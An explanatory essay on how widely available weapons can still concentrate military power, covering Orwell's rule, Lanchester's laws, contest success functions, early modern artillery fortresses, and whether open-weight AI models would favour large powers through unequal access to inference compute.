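# Economies of scale in military technology: how widely available weapons can favour large powers, and whether open AI models would do the same

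## The argument and its terms

Economies of scale in military technology are advantages that grow with the size of whoever uses a weapon or technique. A large state may pay less than a small one for each gun or ship, or get more fighting strength out of each. Where these advantages are strong, a weapon that almost anyone can obtain may still concentrate military power in fewer hands. Writers have long applied this idea to cannon, railways and battleships. It now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because some developers publish models that anyone can download and run.

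By the sixteenth century armies from Western Europe to China had gunpowder, yet historians often credit it with building large states. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, describes how power shifted during the fifteenth century towards rulers who could afford a siege train (the heavy guns that broke down fortress walls, along with their powder, wagons and crews). Towns and castles that would once have held out for months fell in weeks. This benefited the monarchs of France and Spain and the Ottoman, Safavid and Mughal dynasties. But Peifer credits guns with speeding up a change that was already under way, not with creating the modern state, since paid standing forces had begun to appear before guns mattered much in battle.

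### Orwell's rule

George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb* appeared in the British weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, some ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. He argued that ages whose dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, whereas a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand-grenades as democratic ones. Almost any country could make a flintlock musket, and Orwell thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could move it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence.

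Orwell thought that every military development after the rifle had favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over the rest. He counted five states able to wage large-scale war in 1939 and three by 1945. The atomic bomb seemed likely to continue the trend, since only three or four countries had the industry to build one.

Orwell hedged the rule more than people who repeat it usually do. He expected exceptions, and he said that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". When he considered what might reverse the trend, he included methods of fighting as well as weapons, provided they did not depend on huge concentrations of industrial plant.

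That last remark points to a weakness in the rule as he first put it. American rebels carried muskets in the 1770s, but so did the British regulars they fought, and the price of a musket cannot explain an advantage to either side. The difference has to come from what surrounds the gun: drill, powder, pay, food, officers, ships to carry the men. Early modern Europe offers a harder case for Orwell. Peifer reports that small city-states, free cities and half-independent provinces struggled to compete with the gunpowder armies of the monarchies, although many of them owned good guns. (Most of Peifer's period falls before the flintlock that Orwell had in mind, so the two accounts do not flatly contradict each other.)

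The price of a weapon may matter less than what it takes to use it well. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), notes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, while the Chinese navy, after two decades of work, was only beginning to become competent at it. Both countries had heavy industry, but they struggled to operate the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate all of this with the rest of the fleet.

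### The five premises

The argument that qualifies Orwell's rule runs as follows.

1. The technology becomes available to many actors.
2. Its military value depends on a complement that does not spread equally.
3. Larger actors get the complement more cheaply, or gain more than in proportion from it.
4. Smaller actors cannot close the gap by hiring, by pooling, or by holding a sufficient quantity.
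5. So power concentrates.

Strictly, (5) is the conclusion and the other four are what it rests on. The table gives the terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | The spread of a technology to many actors, through copying, sale or publication | Travelling craftsmen and handwritten letters carry the recipe for gunpowder across Europe |
| Complement | Something else an actor must have before a technology gives it military strength | A cannon is of little use to a prince who cannot pay for powder and gunners |
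| Fixed cost | A cost that an actor must pay in full before any benefit arrives, however small the actor | A navy needs a shipyard before it can build its first battleship |
| Economies of scale | Falling cost per unit of strength, or more than proportional strength, as an actor grows | The thousandth gun from a foundry costs less than the first |
| Sufficient quantity | An amount of a weapon beyond which more adds little, so that a small holder can match a large one for that purpose | If ten warheads deter an invasion, the next thousand add little to that purpose |

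Fixed costs are the easiest source of economies of scale to show with numbers. Suppose a foundry costs 10,000 gold coins to build, and each gun then costs another 100. A duke who needs ten guns pays 1,100 coins for each, including 1,000 for the foundry. A king who needs a thousand pays 110 for each. Neither has secret knowledge, and both pay the same for metal. Scale can also be an advantage in battle, if an army of twice the size is more than twice as strong. This would favour the king even if he and the duke paid the same price for every gun.

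Premise (1) separates this argument from Orwell's point about the atomic bomb. If only three or four countries can make a weapon, that alone explains why power gathers in those countries. The premise can also be partly true, since the version that spreads may be older or worse than the best one.

The second premise closely resembles adoption-capacity theory in political science, which Horowitz (2010) sets out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that an actor wishing to adopt a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He uses "diffusion" a little differently from the table. As the *Book Review* in YRIS explains, he wants to account for whether a state adopts a whole military innovation, which takes more than acquiring the equipment. For example, aircraft carriers spread further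 than the practice of fighting with them.

Horowitz's theory does not by itself establish premise (3). Larger actors tend to have more money, but often not more organizational skill, and a large established force may find change harder than a newcomer does. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and led the world in battleships. It then used carriers mainly to carry spotter planes for the battleships, while the Japanese and American navies, with less invested in the old fleet, turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could strike on its own. The scarce complement in this case was organizational skill, and the leading navy was short of it. A case supports the argument only if larger actors can get the scarce complement more easily or put it to better use.

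Premise (4) lists three ways in which a small actor might keep up. First, it can hire expertise it lacks. European master gunners sold their services to whoever paid, and Sultan Mehmed II used German and Hungarian cannon-makers to help him take Constantinople in 1453. But Mehmed was not a small actor, and a market in expertise may give the richest buyer the best gunners. Second, several small actors can pool the cost, as members of a confederation or an alliance do. Third, if a certain quantity of weapons is sufficient for a purpose, the small actor can stop buying once it has that many, and the larger rival's extra weapons no longer matter for that purpose.

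Countries can also counter an expensive weapon with something different, an option the premise leaves out. Most countries have responded to carriers this way. According to the review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz found that far more countries turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles than tried to build carrier fleets. Cheap counters like these can limit what a large power gains from its carriers even if premises (1) to (4) all hold for carriers.

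The final step, from (4) to (5), assumes that the stronger side usually wins. It often does, but the Swiss beat the dukes of Burgundy in the 1470s and the Dutch held off the Spanish crown for eighty years. According to Peifer, small states and rebellious provinces could resist if they had money for disciplined professional troops, modern fortifications, or the help of geography and allies.

### Concentration between states and within them

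"Power concentrates" can mean two things. Concentration between states is military power gathering in fewer or larger states, as in Orwell's count of great powers, which fell from five to three. Concentration within states is power gathering in a ruler or small group at the expense of the population. The dukes of Burgundy, for example, tightened their hold on Flanders and the Low Countries with artillery trains that few rebellious towns could match.

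Orwell treated the two as one, and for the atomic bomb he had some reason to. He feared that it would rob subject peoples of the power to revolt while a handful of super-states divided the world. But he also expected it to make the states that had it militarily equal to each other, even as it widened the gap between them and everyone else.

In other cases the two can move in opposite directions. Take a simple firearm that a government can hand to every adult man. An armed population is harder to oppress, so concentration within the state falls. But if every state can arm its people, the most populous ones field the biggest armies, and concentration between states may rise. Revolutionary France fits this fairly well: a popular uprising brought down the monarchy, and mass armies then overran much of the continent. (Napoleon's crown is a reminder of how briefly the first effect may last.)

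Machines that replace soldiers could have the reverse effect, making power less concentrated between states but more concentrated within one of them. Horowitz's 2018 article suggests that military AI should appeal to rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, which have trouble recruiting and would gladly use capital instead of labour. It should also appeal to autocrats, who distrust their own people and would like to depend on fewer of them in war. If both points are right, a small, wealthy autocracy might draw level with a larger neighbour while its ruler worried less about whether anyone was willing to fight for him.

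### What an open-weight model is, and the question about AI

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what the model produces in response to a given input. The developer sets them through training, a long and expensive computation over enormous quantities of data. A model is closed if its developer keeps the file private and sells access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares open-weight models to open-source software and points out that anyone who has the file can also retrain it, for instance to remove its maker's restrictions.

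After downloading a model, a user must load its parameters into the memory of suitable chips to run it. The chips turn the user's text into numbers and combine these with the parameters in a huge series of multiplications and additions, which produces a fragment of a word. They repeat the process for each further fragment until the answer is complete. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model in this way, as opposed to training it. A user needs more of it to run many copies at once or to have each copy work on a problem for longer.

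An open model's files can be too big for a laptop's memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, it would take up 2.8 terabytes, nearly ninety times the working memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Smaller models run on laptops, and anyone without the hardware for a large one can rent it.

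In 2018, Horowitz saw the computing power needed to create an algorithm as the main barrier to the spread of military AI. If that computing power stayed affordable, he expected military AI to spread quickly, as software does. If only the wealthiest companies and countries could afford it, he expected their advantage to grow. He also wrote that a finished algorithm needs far less computing power to run, which was reasonable for the narrow systems he was discussing, such as image recognition. With an open-weight model, the developer has already paid for training, so the remaining cost for everyone else is inference.

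Supporters of open weights expect publication to spread the benefits of AI widely. They include the 235 companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, according to the count in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) also wants openness, but concedes that computing power at the frontier is increasingly scarce. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares AI with the computers of the 1970s, which became small and cheap enough for people to own. AI systems are instead growing and moving into ever larger data centres, and the few who can afford them may capture all the economic value, though Barak does not think this is inevitable.

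Publishing the weights satisfies premise (1), at least for models somewhat behind the best; Astral Codex Ten puts the lag at about six months. Inference compute is the obvious candidate for the complement in premise (2). It is an open question whether large actors get compute more cheaply or gain more than proportional strength from it, and whether smaller ones can rent it, share it, or manage with a modest amount. A company with enough data centres could also be a large actor, in which case power might become concentrated within a state, in the hands of the company's owners.

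Whether open models would favour large powers also depends on what they are compared with. If a developer keeps its weights secret, it alone decides who may use the model and for what. Publishing the weights could spread power more widely than keeping them secret, but still leave it in fewer hands than before such models existed.

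## Why a larger force can gain more than in proportion

The foundry example covered only the part of premise (3) that concerns price. Whether an army of twice the size is more than twice as strong depends on how the two sides fight. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out the algebra at the start of the First World War. His *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), which grew out of articles he wrote in the autumn of 1914, is mostly about the future of military aeroplanes, but two chapters examine how numbers affect a force's strength in battle.

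### Lanchester's two laws

Lanchester began by comparing swords with rifles. Swordsmen in a line ordinarily fight one against one, so if a general sends twice as many soldiers to one part of the field, the extra men mostly wait behind the fighting line. Riflemen can all fire at the same few opponents, so the extra men can fight too.

Call the number of Blue soldiers still fighting B, and the number of Reds R. In a minute of fighting, one Blue puts k Reds out of action on average, and one Red puts c Blues out of action. These two rates measure the quality of the soldiers and their weapons. Take the swordsmen first, and suppose that D pairs are fighting at a given moment. Over a short time t:

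Blue's losses = c × D × t

Red's losses = k × D × t

So the two sides lose men in the fixed ratio c to k. If the fighters are equal, they fall one for one, and 1,000 Blues who fight 500 Reds to the finish have 500 men left. Under this rule, called the linear law, an army's fighting strength is its numbers multiplied by its quality, so a side with half the men can draw if each one is twice as good.

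With rifles, losses depend on how many people are shooting:

Blue's losses = c × R × t

Red's losses = k × B × t

Multiply the first line by kB and the second by cR. Both right-hand sides become ckBRt, which gives:

kB × Blue's losses = cR × Red's losses

Suppose Blue loses a small number of men, d. Then B² falls by 2Bd − d², and over a short enough time d² is too small to matter. The left-hand side is therefore half the fall in kB², and the right-hand side is likewise half the fall in cR². Since kB² and cR² always fall by the same amount, the difference between them, kB² − cR², stays constant throughout the battle. This is the square law, which says that a force's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

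For 1,000 Blues against 500 equally good Reds, the difference between the squares is 1,000² − 500², or 750,000. It is still 750,000 when the last Red falls, so Blue has √750,000, or about 866, men left. Blue has lost about 134 men, compared with 500 if the two sides had traded losses one for one. At the start, two Blues fire at each Red and only one Red fires back at them, and this imbalance grows as Reds fall.

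The smaller side therefore needs a more than proportionate advantage in quality to force a draw. A draw requires kB² = cR², so if R is half of B, the Reds' quality, c, must be four times k. Quality here covers protection as well as firepower, so the Reds could get their factor of four by shooting twice as fast and being half as easy to hit. Lanchester gave the example of a machine-gunner who can do as much damage in a given time as sixteen riflemen. Under the square law, it takes 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 you would get by dividing 1,000 by sixteen. With only 250 targets, the enemy can concentrate on each gunner the fire that four riflemen would have shared. Each gunner therefore lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman would, and does only four times as much damage before he is hit.

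Dividing a force weakens it for the same reason. If 1,000 Blues fight 1,000 equally effective Reds who are split into two groups of 500, and meet one group at a time, they beat the first with 866 men left and the second with 707 left. Two small allies are in the Reds' position if their armies fight a common enemy one after the other.

The square law holds only if soldiers can aim at individual opponents. If they fire from long range into an area where they know the enemy is, they score more hits when the area is crowded, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. B × R then appears in both equations and cancels, which brings back the linear law. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen under these conditions. The riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and are beaten. But if they advance to close range, where they can aim at individual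 gunners, they can lose half their men on the way and still win with both sides' weapons unchanged. Their strength is then 600², or 360,000, against 16 × 100², or 160,000, for the gunners.

Lanchester made an exception for forces that hide or dig in, and he admitted that no equation could account for morale or leadership. He thought the square law would fit best at sea, where ships cannot dig in and gunners always aim at a particular ship, and in the air, where attackers can come from above and below as well as from every side.

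### From strength to the chance of winning

There is no luck in these equations. With equal riflemen, 501 always beat 500. To allow for luck, economists use a contest success function, which turns the efforts of two sides into a probability of victory. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe the most common version:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x and y are the resources the two sides put into the fight, and p is the first side's chance of winning. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, a term Hirshleifer (2000) uses in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* for the factor that scales how far an advantage in force turns into success. The first side's odds of winning, p/(1 − p), equal (x/y)^m, so a side with twice the other's resources has odds of 2^m to 1.

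| Decisiveness (m) | Odds with twice the resources | Chance of winning with twice the resources | Chance with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 99.99% |

The odds grow more than in proportion to resources only if m is above 1. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a coin toss, whatever resources the two sides commit. As m becomes very large, the stronger side wins every time, as it does in Lanchester's equations. The 2 in Lanchester's square law describes how numbers add up to fighting strength, whereas m describes how reliably an advantage leads to victory, so the 2 is not a value of m.

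The formula also gives both sides equal weight, although a defender often has an edge. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version that gives each side its own weight. If m = 2 and the defender's weight is four times the attacker's, an attacker with twice the defender's resources has only an even chance of winning.

They also describe a version in which the odds depend on the gap between the two sides instead of the ratio. In the table, which uses the ratio, 20 soldiers have the same chance against 10 as 2,000 have against 1,000. In the gap version, the 2,000 are far more likely to win than the 20, so the stronger of two rivals becomes safer if both grow tenfold.

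### Cost, effect and odds

A large power can have three advantages that are easy to confuse: it may pay less for each unit, get more effect from each unit, and have better odds of winning. The foundry described earlier costs 10,000 coins to build and makes guns at 100 coins each, so a duke with 20,000 coins can buy 100 guns and a king with 40,000 can buy 300. The king gets three times the guns for twice the money only because each gun costs him less.

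If all 300 of the king's guns can fire at the duke's 100, and the gunners aim at particular guns, the king has nine times the duke's strength under the square law. But if the hill has room for only 100 guns, the other 200 are spares that will matter later but don't add to the king's opening fire.

A king with nine times the strength can still lose. Under the contest formula, his odds of winning are 3 to 1 at m = 0.5 and 9 to 1 at m = 1. A historian who knew only what each ruler spent and who won might find that twice the money brought odds of 3 to 1, but could not tell how much of this was due to cheap guns, a good position for them or a decisive kind of war.

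### When rivals can coexist

The winner of a war may also take land and people that help it fight the next one. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when rivals in this situation can coexist. By anarchy he meant a system with no authority above the contestants, and he stressed that such a system can be stable. His examples of contestants include countries, Chicago gangs under Prohibition and male elephant seals. Each contestant divides its resources between producing things and fighting to seize or defend resources.

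He found that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

A simplified version shows why decisiveness matters. In it, p is the share of the land a side holds after each round of fighting, and both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on war. If Blue starts a round with r times as much land as Red, it finishes with r^m times as much. At m = 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1, then 1.4 to 1, and keeps shrinking towards equality. At m = 2, a lead of only 1.1 to 1 grows to 1.21, 1.46, 2.1, 4.6 and then 21 to 1 after five rounds. At m = 1 the lead stays the same. The rivals can coexist if m is below 1, but if it is higher, the side that starts ahead eventually absorbs the other, however small its initial lead.

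Anarchy can give way to a more organized system, which Hirshleifer called hierarchy, or to what he called amorphy, where nobody holds any resources for long. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves about too much to be worth defending. Hierarchy is the case that matters for the argument about weapons, because a new technology could raise m and start a run of conquests even if every state had access to it.

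But rivals do not always spend the same fraction on war. In the earlier *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argued that the poorer side often has reason to fight harder, since it gives up less by taking people out of production. The poorer side may then gain on the richer one, unless decisiveness is high. A state with twice the resources may not put twice the effort into a war, so the odds in the table may overstate its advantage.

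Papazyan (2026) applies similar reasoning to the concentration within states described in the first section. In its model, families accumulate power over generations, and power raises their chance of winning conflicts over resources. When nothing checks political competition, power in large societies generally ends up with a few families. Like Hirshleifer's, this result is theoretical and doesn't come from measuring a real society.

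### What tests on real battles found

In the first well-known test of the square law, *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, Engel (1954) fitted it to the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima and found that the curve closely followed American strength from day to day. He had no daily figures for the Japanese, so he could check only one of the two equations against a full record. The close fit is also surprising, because the Japanese fought from caves and tunnels, and Lanchester had excluded dug-in troops.

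Later researchers had daily figures for both sides in two other battles of the Second World War. Bracken (1995) found that the linear law fitted the German offensive in the Ardennes. Fricker (1998) included air sorties in the same campaign and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004) studied the Ardennes and Kursk, a tank battle of 1943. None of the basic laws fitted either battle well, and none was consistently better than the others. This is partly a limitation of the data, because the laws differ most when one side's strength collapses, and large armies seldom fight until that happens. If both sides lose a few per cent a day and receive reinforcements, the linear and square laws can produce similar curves.

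Air combat did not bear out Lanchester's hopes either. In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014) examined several air campaigns and found that attack and defence followed different patterns, with no square law in the fighting. They criticize air-power theorists for overlooking this asymmetry in their enthusiasm for concentration and the offensive.

The equations have had more success with one whole war, the Pacific war between Japan and the United States. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2023) adds a steady flow of new weapons to each side of the square-law model. A country that starts with half as many weapons as its rival and builds them half as fast still needs weapons of four times the quality to hold that rival to a stalemate. With only a few parameters, the model reproduces the broad pattern of Japanese and American shipping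 losses from 1941 to 1945. This gives some support for applying the square law to industrial war at sea, though fitting a model to a war whose outcome is known is easier than predicting one.

Quality can also beat numbers in a small battle. Johnson and MacKay (2015) give the example of the Wagon Box Fight of 1867, in which Crazy Horse had superior numbers and surprise but could not overwhelm a small party of American soldiers. The soldiers had breech-loading rifles and fired from behind a ring of wagon boxes. Johnson and MacKay see the mathematical patterns of Lanchester's laws in the fight. They may be right, but we can't infer much about which law was at work from a single case in which weapons, cover and numbers all differed.

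There is even less evidence on decisiveness. Jia and Skaperdas report that very little empirical research estimates contest success functions for war. The main database of battles covers 1600 to 1989 and includes experts' ratings of factors such as morale and logistics. The experts already knew who had won each battle, and an army may well look better led because it won. The Dupuy Institute's *Tag Lanchester equations*, a collection of posts on combat modelling, describes a wider "Base of Sand" problem, which is that military simulations are based on very little empirical knowledge of how combat works.

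### Biddle on how forces are used

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that counting soldiers and weapons predicts so little because how an army uses its forces usually matters more than how many it has or how advanced its equipment is. By about 1900 firepower had become so deadly that troops moving in large groups in the open could not survive. During the First World War armies developed methods for coping with this, which Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves. These methods are hard to learn because they require junior leaders to make their own decisions and different branches of the army to work closely together.

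Biddle tested this in several ways. He found that the usual measures of material strength, such as economic output, population and military spending, predicted the winners of wars since 1900 little better than a coin toss. He also studied battles that should have gone the other way if numbers or technology decided the outcome. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines in France with a modest overall advantage in numbers and hardly any tanks. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with three armoured divisions, after a huge air bombardment, and failed to break through a weaker German force deployed in depth. Biddle traces both results to how well each side had applied the modern system.

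He accepts that numbers and technology matter. When he simulated a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War on a computer, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis had prepared their positions properly, and also if the Americans had lacked their advanced sights. Better equipment did the most damage to an enemy that made mistakes. If two armies are equally skilled, the larger one should have an advantage.

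An army that hides and disperses denies its enemy the aimed fire that Lanchester's square law assumes. Twice as many guns are of limited use if the gunners cannot see their targets. This weakens premise (3) for land warfare, because a large state does not automatically train its soldiers better than a small one. But training takes time and money, so skill depends partly on resources. Biddle's evidence also concerns conventional armies on land, so it does not show whether an extra battleship is worth more to a large fleet than to a small one.

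### What the formulas are good for

Given this record, nobody should use Lanchester's equations to forecast a battle, but they are still useful for checking claims about quality and quantity. Suppose an air force proposes to replace 200 ordinary fighters with 100 better ones. To keep the force equally strong, each new aircraft must be twice as good as an old one under the linear law, and four times as good under the square law. An official who wants to buy the better aircraft should be able to say which standard they meet and why it applies. Vandenbroucke notes that defence economists already use the equations for this kind of cost comparison, and to work out how to get the most effective equipment from a fixed budget.

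The algebra shows what evidence to look for in historical cases. If a large state had more cannon, we need to know whether it could get them to the same place and fire them at the same enemy. If it won more often, the reason may have been cheaper cannon, better use of them, or a form of war in which small advantages were decisive. Gennaioli and Voth's estimate of how much money helped early modern states win wars bears on the combined effect of these factors but doesn't separate them. We need similar evidence before assuming that running twice as many copies of an AI model brings twice the power, or four times.

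## Fixed costs and pooled defence: the artillery fortress

A city wall is mostly a fixed cost, because even a small city gets little protection until the wall surrounds it completely. Many medieval cities could afford one, but cannon made these walls useless, and a fortress that could withstand cannon cost far more. Mangini and Petroff (2022) argue in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* that this increase in cost helps explain why most of Europe's independent cities became part of territorial states.

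### From the high wall to the bastion

Medieval builders made walls tall rather than thick. A tall wall kept out soldiers with ladders and much of what a trebuchet (a giant catapult) could throw, and thickening it seemed a waste of stone that could make it taller. Armies often besieged walled cities but usually failed. Most of the cities that fell did so because of a revolt inside.

Tall walls were vulnerable to cannon. They were large targets, and if gunners broke through near the bottom, the stonework above fell too. Defenders could not easily shoot back, because the top of a thin wall has no room for heavy guns. The earliest siege guns were hard to move (one Ottoman gun of 1464 weighed nearly 17 tonnes), but from about 1470 French and Burgundian gunmakers produced smaller ones that could travel with an army.

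Italian engineers at first propped up old walls with earth, which absorbed the shot. By about 1525 they had settled on a design known as the trace italienne, a low, very thick wall with a core of earth and a ditch in front. Bastions, which are platforms shaped like arrowheads, stick out at the corners. Soldiers on top of a round tower cannot hit attackers who have reached its foot, but guns on one bastion can fire along the faces of the next, so attackers have nowhere to shelter close to the wall. Besiegers usually had to surround the city and starve it, which took a large army and a long time.

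Defenders with enough money could therefore hold out again. The new walls needed guns and a garrison as well as builders. Artillery also kept improving, so some fortifications were out of date before they were finished.

### Siena and Antwerp

In 1553, the independent Tuscan republic of Siena, under threat from Florence, began to build new fortifications. Mangini and Petroff, relying on the historian Geoffrey Parker, write that Siena finished them before the Florentines arrived, but had spent so much that it could not hire enough mercenaries to defend them and soon surrendered.

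History of War's *Siege of Siena, January 1553- April 1555* dates Siena's surrender to 21 April 1555, when the city was entering its second year under siege. In August 1554 the besiegers had destroyed Siena's field army as it retreated (History of War, *Battle of Marciano, 2 August 1554*) and could then concentrate on the city. Blaise de Monluc, the French officer in charge of the defence, sent away his German mercenaries to save food. In February he expelled 4,400 civilians, half of whom died outside the walls. Welsh concludes in *The cruel siege of Siena* that terror and hunger took the city after guns had failed to.

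The new walls seem to have worked, but Siena also needed food and an army that could drive the besiegers away, and after Marciano it had no second army to send. Siena was fighting the Emperor Charles V as well as Florence. According to the online exhibition *La Guerra di Siena*, the fortified Sienese town of Montalcino survived a siege in 1553 partly because trouble on other fronts forced even Charles to withdraw troops. In 1557 his son Philip II gave Siena to the ruler of Florence.

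Antwerp was much richer, and we have better figures for what its walls cost. It belonged to Charles V's Habsburg lands and had more than 100,000 inhabitants by the 1560s. *The greatest marketplace in the world* (Limberger 2021) describes how the city began new fortifications after troops from the duchy of Guelders attacked it in 1542. Charles's governor, Mary of Hungary, ordered the work but left the city to pay for all of it. Ordinary borrowing and taxes on consumer goods fell far short, so Antwerp borrowed more than two million guilders in short-term loans from German firms and local merchants.

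Few other cities could have borrowed so much. An English observer reported in about 1564 that thirty or forty Antwerp merchants could lend up to 300,000 guilders without harming their business. To repay the short-term loans, the city sold annuities, which gave the buyer a yearly income in return for a lump sum. According to a treatise of 1595, annuities carried 6.25 per cent interest, compared with 8 to 12 per cent or more for short-term loans. At the annuity rate, borrowing two million guilders would cost 125,000 guilders a year in interest.

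This is hard to compare with Antwerp's annual revenue, because the walls barely appear in the city's accounts before 1545. Limberger finds in *City government and public services in Antwerp, 1500-1800* that debt payments made up 58 per cent of the city's spending in 1530–45. Much of that debt must have been older than the walls, which the city only began in 1542. By 1569 Antwerp had sold annuities worth 4.6 million guilders, nearly seven times as much as Bruges. Some of this debt came from other projects, and the emperor had also used the city's credit for his own loans.

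The city tried to control the cost. Its contractors swore an oath to get the work done at the lowest price, according to the City of Antwerp's *Spaanse omwalling*, and builders tested one quarry's stone by firing cannonballs at it. There was still a major corruption scandal, and the central government took over choosing the officials in charge of the works. In 1566 the city's ward officials warned that Antwerp could not repay its debts if trade broke down. It did break down during the Dutch revolt, and the city was still collecting taxes for the sixteenth-century walls in 1665–80. Besides the walls, De Vijlder and Limberger (2014) blame the city's financial trouble on the economic climate, relations with the state and long-standing, inflexible arrangements.

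Antwerp already belonged to one of the largest states in Europe, yet it paid the whole cost of its artillery fortress itself. Its case is evidence that these fortresses were expensive, but not that joining a state made them affordable.

### The arithmetic of borders

A large state can save money by fortifying its border and leaving the cities in the middle with their old walls. Suppose a duchy and a kingdom are both square, and each needs a fortress every 20 kilometres along its border. A fortress costs 100,000 coins, and each square kilometre yields 100 coins a year in tax.

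| | Duchy | Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each side | 40 km | 80 km |
| Area | 1,600 km² | 6,400 km² |
| Border | 160 km | 320 km |
| Fortresses | 8 | 16 |
| Total cost | 800,000 coins | 1,600,000 coins |
| Yearly tax | 160,000 coins | 640,000 coins |
| Years of tax needed | 5 | 2.5 |

The kingdom has four times the duchy's area but only twice its border. A fortress costs the king and the duke the same, but the king has twice as much land to tax for each one. If the shape stays the same, the length of the border grows with the square root of the area, so the cost of fortresses per square kilometre halves whenever the area quadruples.

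Long, thin or scattered territories save less, because they have more border for their size. The saving also depends on invaders being unable to go round the fortresses, and Mangini and Petroff give two reasons why they often couldn't. Armies wanted to capture cities, for their taxes or for plunder to pay the troops, and strong border cities meant going further to find an easy target. The garrison of a fortified city could also come out and attack them.

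French kings seem to have understood this. Before gunpowder, France's strong city walls were as likely to stand in the interior as near the border. Later walls clustered near the country's expanding eastern frontier, and many were part of the plan that the engineer Vauban carried out for Louis XIV. An existing fortress could also be worth capturing. Spain improved the walls of Gravelines several times before France took the town in the 1650s and upgraded them again.

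### Why cities did not simply pool their defence

In principle, independent cities could get the same saving without a king. Four duchies like the one in the table need 32 fortresses if each defends all its borders. If they fit together into a larger square and trust each other, they can leave their shared borders open and build only 16.

But they have to agree who pays. Suppose a border fortress costs 100,000 coins and is worth 40,000 to each of four cities. If they share the cost equally, each pays 25,000 and is 15,000 better off. An interior city may refuse to pay, knowing that the fortress will protect it anyway. The other three can still afford to build, at about 33,000 each, so the city that refused gets its 40,000 of protection for nothing. If a second city tries the same thing, the last two would have to pay 50,000 each, and the fortress never gets built. (Computing power is easier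 to share in this respect, because its owner can shut out anyone who hasn't paid.)

The border city is willing to spend money to protect its own streets and food supply, but it has little reason to pay for the extra strength that would protect cities further back. A rich interior city may prefer to build a fortress around itself, which helps nobody else and may have little strategic value in that location.

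Cities that expect to need each other for decades can punish free riders by refusing to help them next time. Mangini and Petroff think this threat was much weaker when cities were in constant danger, because a city that might fall in the next war could not count on future cooperation.

Allies could also be rivals. Delft stopped its neighbour The Hague from building walls because it feared The Hague would become too powerful. When Spain later threatened the Dutch Republic, Delft suggested burning The Hague down so that the Spanish could not occupy it. In Switzerland, Protestant and Catholic members of the Confederacy went to war with each other in 1529 and 1531. Both the Republic and the Confederacy survived these quarrels, so pooling defence was difficult but possible.

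The Hanseatic League, an association of trading cities in northern Europe, defeated Denmark in the late fourteenth century and seized Danish territory in what is now Sweden. Its members then argued over who should pay to defend this land, and the League gave it up because no city would bear the cost for the benefit of the others. This happened well over a century before the trace italienne, so the new fortresses cannot have caused the dispute, but they could have made such disputes worse by raising the sums involved. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt instead argues that states replaced the League because they were better at managing trade between cities.

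### Testing the theory on 6,000 cities

Mangini and Petroff tested their theory with a map of city fortifications that Heinz Stoob published in 1988. It covers 6,378 fortified cities, from central France to the Polish-Russian border, and sorts their walls into six types and four building periods. Only two of the types could certainly withstand cannon, and the map records 433 examples of these from after 1450. They combined the map with data on state borders at five-year intervals. Their paper is a draft from September 2022, and the list of papers on Petroff's website, *Historical Political Economy*, still described it as a draft in June 2026.

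They first asked whether later walls were built closer to borders. For each wall they divided the distance to the nearest border by the distance to the centre of the state, so a low ratio means the wall is near the border. The typical ratio for walls built after 1450 was about a third of the earlier figure. Some of this drop may come from the method, which used the lowest ratio each city had at any time in the period. The period after 1450 is long, so borders had more time to pass close to a city. Among walls built after 1450, the ratio for cannon-proof walls was about 30 per cent lower than for simpler ones, but this difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only after adjusting for location, rivers, terrain and other features of the site.

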